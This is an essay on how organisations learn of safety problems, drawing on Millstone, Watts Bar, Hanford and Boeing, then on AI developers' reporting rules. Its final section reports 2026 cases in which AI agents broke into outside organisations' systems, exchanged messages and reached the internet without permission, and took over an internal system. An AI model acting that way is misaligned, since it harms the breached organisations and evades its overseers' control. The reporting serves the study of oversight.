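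In May 1998 the NRC's commissioners agreed that the company had improved enough to support a restart of Unit 3, but they kept the overseer, Little Harbor, in place (NRC (1999)). Its role then shrank while the NRC watched whether the improvement lasted. Commissioner Diaz concluded that it had lasted for seven months with "minimal involvement" from the consultants (Diaz (1999), *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*). The commissioners lifted the order in early 1999, but the company agreed to keep using Little Harbor. In 2000 Little Harbor was still presenting audits to the commissioners, and NRC staff had completed their third inspection of the work environment in less than a year (NRC).

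Reducing the overseer's role before lifting the order was a sensible test, because workers may speak freely only while they have an outsider to turn to, but seven months was a short trial. Diaz also based his view on the work environment and the concerns programme, and did not cite an estimate of how many known problems staff had reported.

By 2021 Millstone had a different owner, Dominion Energy. Its chief nuclear officer told a local newspaper's editorial board that employees did not fear raising nuclear safety issues (The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021)). An owner would probably say this whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence that the recovery lasted.

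### The event that Watts Bar's operators left out of the log

On 11 November 2015, operators were restarting one of the two reactors at Watts Bar after maintenance. They closed one of the routes by which water leaves the cooling system. Over the next hour and twenty minutes, the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the system at the right pressure, rose uncontrollably from about 45% to 79%. The operators reopened the route and regained control, but did not record the loss of control or the recovery in the control-room log.

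In 2020 the NRC concluded that the operators had let production override safety and that the missing log entries had significantly impeded its review. It also found that a TVA employee had wilfully given its investigators incomplete and inaccurate information in December 2015. The penalties came to $903,471 (NRC (2020)).

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that runs Watts Bar, accepted that the poor log-keeping broke the rules but thought the violation had little safety significance. With one exception, it denied deliberate misconduct by its staff. TVA also objected to being cited for breaking its own procedure on cautious decision-making. It argued that the procedure set out general principles, and that enforcing them would turn a policy on culture into a binding rule. The NRC cited the violation anyway but did not impose a fine for it. TVA's objection has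 some merit, because a company that expects penalties for falling short of an ambitious procedure has a reason to write a vaguer one.

The NRC began reviewing the work environment at Watts Bar in late 2015. In January 2016 TVA's inspector general, who is independent of its managers, received a hotline complaint about a chilled or hostile environment in Operations, the department that runs the reactors. The inspector general passed information to the NRC, which sent its letter that March.

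The NRC's letter asked TVA to assess the problem itself, using people independent of the department concerned, and to send a plan within 30 days. TVA had to explain how it would check other departments and measure whether its actions worked. The NRC also asked it to tell the workforce about the letter. Unlike the Millstone order, the letter did not require an outside overseer or stop the plant from running.

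### TVA's 51 corrective actions

TVA replied in April with its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016). A TVA vice-president acknowledged that some workers may have felt intimidated, or may have seen production put ahead of safety, as the company prepared to start the second reactor. Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment* describes a 17-page reply listing meetings, surveys and messages from managers.

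The inspector general hired nuclear consultants to examine the reply, and their findings, based on more than 400 interviews, appear in TVA OIG's *Request for Final Action* (2017). TVA had attributed the problem largely to middle managers who communicated badly with a small group in Operations, and to employees who believed, without good reason, that managers were retaliating. The consultants disagreed. They found that mistrust was site-wide, that some senior managers had intimidated people, and that several site leaders still denied there was a problem. They did not expect TVA's 51 corrective actions to produce lasting change, because the company had misunderstood the cause.

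TVA disputed the consultants' methods and called their information out of date, although it generally agreed with their recommendations. It said it had acknowledged the chilled environment and management's part in creating it. The 400 interviews were not a random sample, and the consultants did not look for unsafe conditions. But NRC inspectors and a consultant's separate assessment found many of the same problems.

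TVA had already had several warnings. In 2009, after a maintenance mechanic at its Browns Ferry plant lost his position for raising a concern, the NRC issued an order covering all three of TVA's nuclear stations. Surveys of Watts Bar in 2009 and 2011 showed mistrust, and a 2013 survey put the plant in the bottom tenth of the industry for safety culture and for freedom to raise concerns. TVA's response did not remove the fear that the surveys had detected.

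Such a programme may involve little, as one of TVA's earlier responses shows. In 2013, TVA investigated why its flood plans at the Watts Bar and Sequoyah plants were inadequate and found weaknesses in its safety culture. Its main remedy was a set of policy statements, procedures to carry them out, messages to explain them and a scheme to monitor the result. TVA later counted the same remedy as a response to other failures. The consultants could not identify which of TVA's past actions had improved the culture, and none seemed to have improved it for long.

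### What the inspectors found next

The first follow-up came in September 2016 (NRC, *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant*, 2016). Inspectors found that conditions had improved in Operations but that other departments had substantial weaknesses. TVA had told the NRC that the problem was limited to Operations.

Inspectors reported again in March 2017. They concluded that the plant's audits, self-assessments and use of lessons from elsewhere adequately supported nuclear safety (NRC (2017)). But they found that the plant had no clear or independent criteria for judging its safety culture, and that site leaders tended not to be self-critical enough. TVA had also told the NRC, in the letter meant to show that it would listen to its staff, that it had finished evaluating how well it was carrying out the 2009 order, when it had not.

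The 2009 order required TVA to check, before disciplining or dismissing anyone, that the decision was lawful and would not deter other staff from raising concerns. Inspectors found that Watts Bar had not done this properly from November 2014 to August 2016 (NRC, 2017). The failure continued for about five months after the NRC's letter. This finding is more useful than the number of training sessions because it concerns how managers treated people.

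In July 2017, after mediation, the NRC issued a new order listing many actions that TVA had agreed to take. In October 2018 the two held a public meeting to review progress (Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*). A year later TVA told the NRC that it had met the conditions for closing the letter and was ready for a final check. In March 2020, four years after the letter, the NRC agreed that TVA had made progress. The Millstone order had lasted a little over two years.

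### What a rise in complaints to the regulator can mean

In 2016 the NRC received 34 safety complaints, which it calls allegations, about Watts Bar, more than about any other plant in the country. Sequoyah came second with 18. Watts Bar's rate rose from just over two a month in the first eight months to four a month in the last four, after TVA had taken many of its corrective actions. The inspector general saw this as a worrying sign that people still did not trust their managers.

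That is a plausible reading, but people may also complain more because they have learned that the regulator will listen. The whole workforce was supposed to have heard about the NRC's letter. An invented plant shows why the number of complaints cannot settle the question. Its staff know of 100 problems a year:

| | Told to managers | Told only to the regulator | Told to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
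| At the start | 40 | 4 | 56 |
| Staff come to trust the regulator more | 40 | 8 | 52 |
| Staff lose trust in managers | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Staff come to trust managers more | 70 | 2 | 28 |
| Staff lose trust in everyone | 20 | 2 | 78 |

Complaints to the regulator can double because people have become slightly more open or much more secretive, and can halve because the programme has succeeded or because people at the plant have stopped raising concerns. Confidential interviews can help to show which has happened.

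At Watts Bar, the interviews support the inspector general's interpretation, because workers distrusted both their managers and the internal channels. At Sequoyah, operations staff generally told interviewers that they felt able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The complaints there may have come from other departments, but a high number of complaints alone would not have shown which plant had the deeper problem.

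### Hanford took eight years to close one recommendation

At Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State, the contractor Bechtel National began building a plant in 2001 to turn much of the site's 56 million gallons of radioactive waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer with another contractor, URS, questioned whether Bechtel had met a milestone that earned it a multi-million-dollar bonus. His attorney said that he then ended up in a basement cubicle with no meaningful work (EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011)). His complaint led to an investigation by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Department of Energy.

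In June 2011 the Board sent the energy secretary a formal recommendation, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (DNFSB, 2011). Unlike the NRC, the Board could not fine anyone or keep a plant closed. The department asked to see the Board's investigative files to assess the findings. The request was reasonable for an organisation facing serious criticism, but employees who talk to an investigator may worry about who will read the file.

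The department sent an implementation plan that December. The Hanford Advisory Board's *Waste Treatment Plant (WTP) Safety Culture* (2012) raised serious concerns about the design's technical adequacy and the treatment of workers. The two concerns are difficult to separate, because technical problems may go uncorrected if engineers are afraid to point them out.

Dillon and Schneidmiller (2015) reported in *DOE Nearly Done With Commitments on Hanford Plant Safety Culture* that the department had carried out nearly all its commitments by July 2015. Even so, the Board planned a hearing on whether workers could alert management to problems. It did not close the recommendation until July 2019, when its chairman wrote that the department had "adequately addressed the underlying causes" (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019)).

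The plant had still not begun to process waste, so the Board could not compare reports with operating incidents. It could have checked how many of the design problems that engineers knew about appeared in the project's records. Without such figures, the closing letter records the Board's judgement that conditions had improved but does not show how much more willing engineers had become to object.

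### Boeing asks its workers to speak up

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a federal law required an expert panel to review the company's safety management. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, described a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

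The FAA lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of the company's work on its behalf, so they may have to block something their own employer wants. Boeing had reorganised their unit to make interference and retaliation harder. But Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) notes that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough (temporarily lay off). A no-retaliation policy is hard to enforce here because a manager can give many innocent reasons for a poor ranking.

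Members of the panel went to the Senate that April. Rosenblatt's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that they had found workers feared retaliation and lacked confidence that their suggestions would lead to changes. These are the two causes of silence in the NRC's explanation of a chilled environment.

Boeing was already asking people to speak up. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Eight people had minor injuries (NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*), and early findings showed that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. A month later, a Boeing executive told suppliers that the company needed "a free-to-speak-up culture" and that managers had to listen to mechanics (HeraldNet's *At aerospace gathering in Lynnwood, Boeing urges workers to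 ‘speak up’* (2024)). Boeing also paused production so that managers could hear directly from workers.

Merle Meyers, a Boeing quality manager until 2023, told Chokshi (2024), in *Ex-Everett Boeing manager says workers mishandled parts to meet deadlines*, that speed had gradually displaced quality as the company's priority. He had hundreds of pages of emails and other documents to support his concerns. If he was right, encouraging people to speak up would not be enough, because a mechanic who stops a job to report a fault also delays the aeroplane.

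The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and began tracking their completion, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). CBS News reported that in June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, called for another independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The NTSB also blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing deal with repeated defects in its factories. Boeing said it regretted the accident and was still improving safety and quality. The FAA said it had fundamentally changed its oversight (WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*).

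### The evidence from Boeing in 2026

Boeing told a French financial news service that its customers, its employees, industry experts and politicians could see improvements. Two former managers told the service that the basic problems remained, and the union for Boeing's engineers and technical staff declined to comment (Zonebourse's *Boeing*). One of the critics, Meyers, knows the company well, but he had left three years earlier and cannot have seen from the inside whether it had changed since the door-plug accident.

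In a lawsuit reported in September, a pilot alleges that Boeing's human resources department forwarded his confidential complaint to the manager he had complained about (Romero, 2026, *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR*). The lawsuit alone doesn't establish that this happened, much less that it is common. But colleagues who believe the allegation may trust confidential channels less, even if a court eventually rejects it. American aviation's confidential reporting system avoids this risk by keeping reporters' names from their employers.

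On 10 November 2026, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, said the company had to stay close to workers on the factory floor to keep difficult safety information flowing as it increased production (Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026)). He said people's willingness to share it depended on whether they trusted the reporting channels and were certain they would not suffer for it. The day before, Boeing's commercial aircraft division had announced it would cut 5% of its jobs (Boursorama's *Boeing veut renforcer le dialogue avec ses salariés*).

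The job cuts were a response to slow production and may be unrelated to reporting. But if managers help decide who leaves, workers have a particular reason not to annoy them during the cuts. The expert panel had already identified furlough rankings as a means of retaliation. Boeing could reduce this fear by having someone outside the worker's department check each proposed dismissal, as TVA was supposed to do at Watts Bar.

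Boeing does not appear to have published 2026 figures on how many people used its speak-up channel. The FAA would need to compare any such figures with the defects that inspectors found independently.

### Was it the overseer, the new managers or the programme?

The evidence of recovery is strongest at Millstone, the only one of these sites where a regulator required both an outside overseer and a shutdown. Outside verification is probably part of the explanation, but survey firms, consultants, the inspector general and the NRC also examined Watts Bar, and all reported problems there. TVA could disagree with them and keep the plant running, whereas Northeast Utilities could not restart a reactor until the NRC was satisfied.

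This gave the two companies very different incentives. A reactor that sells $1 million of electricity a day would earn back the $903,471 in penalties over the 2015 start-up in less than a day. At Millstone, the NRC imposed a then-record fine of $2.1 million, but repair costs and lost revenue from the closed reactors nearly bankrupted the owner. Such pressure can also backfire, because a manager whose plant loses $1 million a day has a strong reason to tell an overseer that everyone now feels free to speak. It therefore mattered that Little Harbor could survey staff itself and report directly to the NRC.

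An investigation can also lose its independence while the report is being written. At Watts Bar, the inspector general's consultants found evidence that managers had improperly influenced investigations that were supposed to be independent. In its analyses, TVA called the environment "degraded" instead of "chilled", the NRC's term. Another consultant, hired by TVA itself, also advised it to stop using "degraded". The word leaves out the fear of retaliation, which the NRC had asked TVA to address.

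New managers can improve conditions quickly, at least for some workers. Watts Bar's new site vice-president wrote to everyone in April 2016 to accept responsibility for the problem, and workers described him as more approachable. The NRC saw better conditions in Operations by September, but TVA was also taking other corrective actions at the time. Replacing a leader also leaves in place the supervisors who work with people every day, and later interviews showed that many workers still did not believe management was sincere.

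The evidence is weakest for programmes of meetings, messages and surveys on their own. TVA had tried these for years before the NRC's letter, and its surveys mostly showed that the programmes were not working. Such a programme may still have helped at Millstone, where the company also had to protect people who raised concerns and deal with what they reported. But its effect there is impossible to separate from the effects of the shutdown and the overseer. A regulator could learn more by requiring the same programme at several plants and adding an outside overseer at only some.

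## What is asked of AI developers, and would it produce honest reports?

The nuclear regulator could keep Millstone's reactors shut until it was satisfied that staff felt free to raise concerns. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, work under newer and looser rules, many of which they wrote themselves. The rules borrow heavily from older industries, with anonymous reporting lines, promises of non-retaliation and references to "risk culture". Hardly anyone has published evidence on whether these rules lead staff to report more.

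### What writers on AI took from safety science

David Manheim, who studies AI policy, argued in 2023 that AI companies need a safety culture because most other safety measures depend on one. An audit, for example, can help a company find problems if the company cares about safety, but is otherwise a formality. He wanted this culture to include open reporting of near misses. In a collection of material on AI incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues add that regular reporting makes it normal to admit mistakes.

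Manheim expected this to be difficult. People pay attention to dangers they meet every day, but many of AI's risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than the developers. Pilots, by contrast, share the risk of a crash with their passengers. Other industries also built their safety cultures around checklists, drills and other routines for known dangers, while AI researchers still disagree about what the dangers are. Manheim hoped that audits and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, could become similar routines.

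*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. The last is that blame is the enemy of safety, so investigators should ask how the whole system produced a loss before they ask whose fault it was. Another is that systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and companies need reports from staff to notice the drift. According to Dobbe, people avoid a reporting system if it is confusing, if nobody follows up their reports, or if they fear someone will use a report against them.

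His remedy is a just culture, built in three steps that he takes from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. First, the company should handle mishaps separately from performance reviews, explain how it judges people and let them appeal. Second, it should involve people from across the organisation in those judgements. Third, it should decide who chooses these people, so that top managers do not control the process by picking them. The North Sea oil companies whose workers concealed accidents had failed at the first step, because accidents counted in appraisals.

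Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are the most sceptical of these writers. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they take up Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, a safety culture may allow a junior engineer to object, but the objection will change nothing unless the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, and their managers launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissent needs "protected channels, standing, and real capacity to affect decisions".

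They also doubt that a company can solve the problem by appointing an official critic, because in experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had little effect when teammates saw the role as a formality. They prefer an arrangement that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and once a service has used up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features. Managers can still override them, but have to account for it afterwards. An engineer who reports a problem therefore doesn't have to win the same argument every time.

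### What has to come first

All three would agree that technical fixes are not enough and that companies should not punish honest mistakes. They disagree about what makes the other measures work. Manheim thinks culture gives audits and standards their value, so industry leaders have to commit to safety first. Kroll and colleagues put power and incentives first. They think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure must come from outside, for instance from regulation. Dobbe is closer to Manheim because he makes managers responsible for building the culture, but Dekker's steps would also take some power from those managers.

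The nuclear cases fit Kroll and colleagues' argument better. The Tennessee Valley Authority spent years on messages and surveys without removing the fear at Watts Bar, while Millstone's owner could not sell electricity until it had changed. Mersey Care is a partial counter-example, because its managers gave up much of their power to suspend staff even though no regulator had ordered them to. But they were trying to solve a costly problem of their own, and an AI developer whose models sell well may not think it has one.

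The writers also focus on different harms. Manheim worries about rare and future dangers. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and want attention on harm that is already happening, such as a widely used health care model that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Dobbe's examples include a Dutch scandal in which officials, using a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. People mostly report what they have learned to regard as reportable, so a developer that trains its staff to look for models that evade their restrictions may receive many reports of evasion but none of a biased medical score.

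### Nobody has settled what an incident is

An AI incident is harder to define than a derailment. Stein-Perlman and colleagues found that writers on AI defined "incident" more or less broadly depending on what they wanted reports for. One definition they quote, from a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, covers any undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. That includes near misses, but it could also include much of what happens when a developer tests a new model.

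Suppose a developer runs a model 100,000 times, and in 50 runs the model tries to reach a website it is not allowed to use. A filter blocks 48 of the attempts. One company might record two incidents and 48 near misses. Another might record one incident, because a single flaw explains all 50 attempts. A third might record none, because finding such behaviour is the purpose of testing. All three could be honest, but a regulator who compared their totals would learn more about how they define incidents than about their models or candour.

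Experts agreed that AI developers should report incidents long before anyone had settled what counts as one. In a 2023 survey that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, 49 of 51 respondents agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses to the appropriate public bodies and to each other. At the time, Stein-Perlman and colleagues knew of no incident-reporting policy at any major AI developer, although one of them had heard that some developers tracked some incidents.

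Brundage and colleagues argued that developers might withhold incident reports even if they supported sharing them, because the company that shares an incident bears the embarrassment while everyone else learns from it. If a report costs the company $10 million in lost business and saves each of five competitors $4 million, the competitors gain $20 million in total, but the company still loses by publishing it. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral third party collect the reports and remove the company's name. This would protect the company from the public, as NASA's system protects a pilot from the regulator, but it would not protect the employee who first has to tell the company.

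Another proposal in the collection, by Kris Shrishak, comes closer to the aviation model. He wanted near-miss reporting to be voluntary, confidential and easy, and reporters to receive proof of submission and limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would run the database, and more serious incidents would go to a separate, compulsory system. This would probably work best for events that the developer is willing to admit. The immunity is only from regulators' fines, so an engineer whose company wanted to hide a near miss would also need protection from dismissal.

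### What the law asks for

The main legal duties concern documents. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how two jurisdictions have since built on these. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

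As at Watts Bar, penalising a company for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write vaguer ones. Stelling and colleagues found that, for important steps like pausing development, most frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider", which a company can hardly violate.

The EU code also has measures on risk culture and serious-incident reporting, and both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report safety incidents to the authorities. These duties mainly concern how candid a company is with the state. A company can report only what its monitoring has detected or its staff have told it, so an honest report may still omit incidents that engineers did not disclose.

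Legal risk can also make a company wary of written complaints. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that an internal complaint about AI can raise questions about a company's disclosure duties, internal controls and even criminal liability. It also warns that companies accused of interfering with whistleblowers may face criminal consequences. A sensible response would be to investigate every complaint properly, but a nervous general counsel might ask staff to phone instead of writing. The safety adviser on the British construction site had a similar worry about the observation cards.

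Legal protection for employees who report is uneven. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, describes American law as a patchwork and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act as still a proposal. According to the same notes, EU protection was expected to begin in 2026. A law that protects people who report violations may also do little for an engineer who has seen something alarming that breaks no rule.

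### What developers promise their own staff

OpenAI's rules are the easiest to examine because the company publishes them. Under the policy OpenAI (2026) revised in January, employees can raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy, and the company prohibits retaliation. Since April 2024 they have been able to call an anonymous hotline at any hour, and they may also report to government agencies. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some cases may reach the board's audit committee.

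So the people who receive a report mostly work for the managers it may embarrass. OpenAI's policy also distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, which current and former staff still may not do unless the law protects the disclosure. OpenAI first published the policy in October 2024, after a public row. Insiders had complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require them to ask permission before going to a regulator, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop anyone from going to a regulator.

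Other developers have told the public less. *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and xAI said they had whistleblowing policies but did not publish them, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, campaigns for companies to publish their policies. In an undated table on AIWI's *AI Companies* page, OpenAI is the only one of six developers with a public policy. The table may be out of date, since Transformer reported that Anthropic was going to release its own.

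Some companies also make promises to staff in their safety frameworks. In its May 2025 version, Anthropic said employees could anonymously notify its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, if the company broke its own rules. Reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft offered anonymity and protection from retaliation, and xAI promised to protect staff who warned government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

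Most of these channels are for reporting that somebody has broken a rule. The near-miss reporting that Manheim wanted also covers events where everyone followed the rules and something still nearly went wrong. An engineer who misconfigures a test and notices before it causes harm is unlikely to call a whistleblowing line, because the only wrongdoing she could report is her own. Aviation has a separate route for such cases. A developer that offers only a speak-up channel may learn of scandals but miss the small mistakes that come before accidents.

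### Two ratings that rank the same companies differently

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. They gave separate marks for risk culture and speak-up culture:

| Company | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 75% |
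| NVIDIA | 75% | 10% or lower |
| OpenAI | 10% or lower | 25% |

On each measure, most of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower, but the low scorers were not all the same from one measure to the next. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, also received 90% for speak-up culture, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The two entries of "10% or lower" come from the range Stelling and colleagues give for most of the low scorers, not from individual scores, so either actual score could be somewhat higher.

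The reasons for the marks have little to do with candour. Anthropic earned its 50% for risk culture with compulsory training in information security, and xAI earned the same mark for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. NVIDIA did more to uncover problems, with safety drills and interviews in which engineers could describe early signs of risk.

OpenAI's low mark for speak-up culture shows how much a rating depends on which document the rater reads. Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks, and OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy without promising non-retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in the policy itself, which it publishes separately. AIWI, which looked at whether companies had published their policies, ranked OpenAI above Anthropic, the reverse of their order in the table. Neither rating is wrong, but they don't measure what happens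 to an employee who reports something.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes, or less than it promises. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic has also replaced the framework they assessed, so its 90% does not describe its current rules. A promise of non-retaliation is untested until somebody makes an unwelcome report. At Watts Bar, managers did not check disciplinary decisions properly even under a federal order.

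AIWI also looked for evidence of results, such as how many reports a company received, what it did about them, and how many people left after making one. None of the six developers published any. Such figures would help, as long as nobody treated a low number of reports as good news. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Like Edmondson's hospital units, these companies may be better at hearing about problems, although this too is only a correlation.

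### What staff have told researchers

The evidence from inside AI developers is thin. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and found that many did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another said that managers were automatically told who had attended whistleblowing training, which would put off the people who needed it.

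The Cognitive Revolution adds that most of the insiders AIWI surveyed did not know whether their company had a policy. About half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. A promise of non-retaliation would not solve that problem, just as it would not help the hospital staff who did not recognise harm.

Neither account gives the number of people who took part, so "most" could mean 8 people or 80. People who distrust their employer may also be more willing to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The answers show that these fears exist at AI developers, but not how common they are.

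A newer survey could improve on this. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and how their company evaluates concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about who employs the respondent, which protects respondents but may make it impossible to compare companies. No results appear to be out yet.

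AIWI also has to keep impostors out of the survey without identifying anyone. It tells respondents that it collects no metadata, yet it also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect false entries. It may mean two different kinds of data, but a cautious engineer could reasonably stop filling in the survey. Many of the Chinese nurses doubted their anonymity even though they had less reason to.

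AIWI has collected cases of known whistleblowers that show what they achieved and lost by raising concerns. It advises insiders that the right course depends on what they have signed, what they have already raised and what the company has in place. But such a collection is likely to miss people whose managers quietly dealt with the problem and people who never spoke up, so it cannot show how often internal reporting works.

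### Job offers, shares and secrets

Employees of AI developers are in some ways better placed to speak up than the workers in earlier cases. Kroll and colleagues note that companies compete hard for leading experts, who do move to employers that seem more serious about safety. Dismissal threatens these experts much less than it threatens a railway contractor's worker with no guaranteed hours. Some employees also speak publicly, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July as concern about the technology grew.

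Signing a letter with 1,300 others is safer than reporting that your own team skipped a test, and it gives managers less to act on. People who can easily find another job may also leave instead of reporting. Long-serving workers at the Australian refinery knew of hazards that the written procedures missed. When an AI researcher leaves after two years, the developer may lose that kind of knowledge, and a confidentiality agreement may stop her from sharing it with her next employer.

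Pay in company shares gives staff reasons both to report and to stay silent. Suppose an engineer holds shares worth $2 million, and a report that delays a product would lower their value by 1%. Reporting would cost her $20,000 and would cost 1,000 colleagues with similar holdings $20 million in total, far more than the lost bonuses in the construction crew example. But if staying silent leaves a 5% chance of an accident that halves the company's value, silence costs her $50,000 on average. Shares therefore encourage reporting when staff believe that the danger is real and that someone will act on the report, but discourage it when staff think the problem will probably never come to light.

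Secrecy is harder to overcome. A pilot can describe a wrong altitude without giving away anything a competitor would want, but a useful account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it. The employee must then judge whether the law protects her disclosure, perhaps without being able to show an outside adviser the details. Kroll and colleagues cite a proposal by Keller and Aplin to limit trade-secret rights so that people could make targeted disclosures about how AI systems behave.

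AI developers have one advantage over refineries because computers can record much of what a model does. A developer could compare a sample of those records with the incidents that staff reported, as hospital reviewers do with patients' notes. The comparison would be less useful for human decisions. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools automatically keep a history of changes to the code, while the reasons for changing a requirement or a goal are recorded, at best, in improvised notes. The records might show that a model got past a filter, but not that an engineer had warned about the filter a month earlier and a manager told her to carry on.

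## How did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the public learned that AI agents, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had repeatedly broken into or misused other organisations' computers. Most of the agents were unreleased models that developers were training or testing. The cases provide some evidence of how candid developers were with victims, regulators and the public, but much weaker evidence of how candid their staff were with managers.

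A developer may take weeks to notice what its agents did, or it may notice and then wait before telling anyone. Better monitoring could shorten the time it takes to notice, but not the wait before disclosure.

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | First made public by | Delay from start of event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
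| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, late September | About 14 weeks |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May–2 July | Unclear, but weeks before 5 September | Reuters and outside researchers, 4 September | Nearly 17 weeks |
| Three companies (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Anthropic, 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks |

Anthropic's models hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as The Financial Express reported. The earliest of those tests took place in April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

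Only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted such failures when KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that other developers might have had unreported incidents. Meta later disclosed incidents of its own, according to Mission Local.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI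 learned it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore took a week after the breach ended to recognise it, and one day to publish. Publishing that quickly is impressive, but by then OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had gone public and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. We cannot tell from this episode what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed the breach.

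There had been warnings for weeks. In its August technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test who were also exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
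- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

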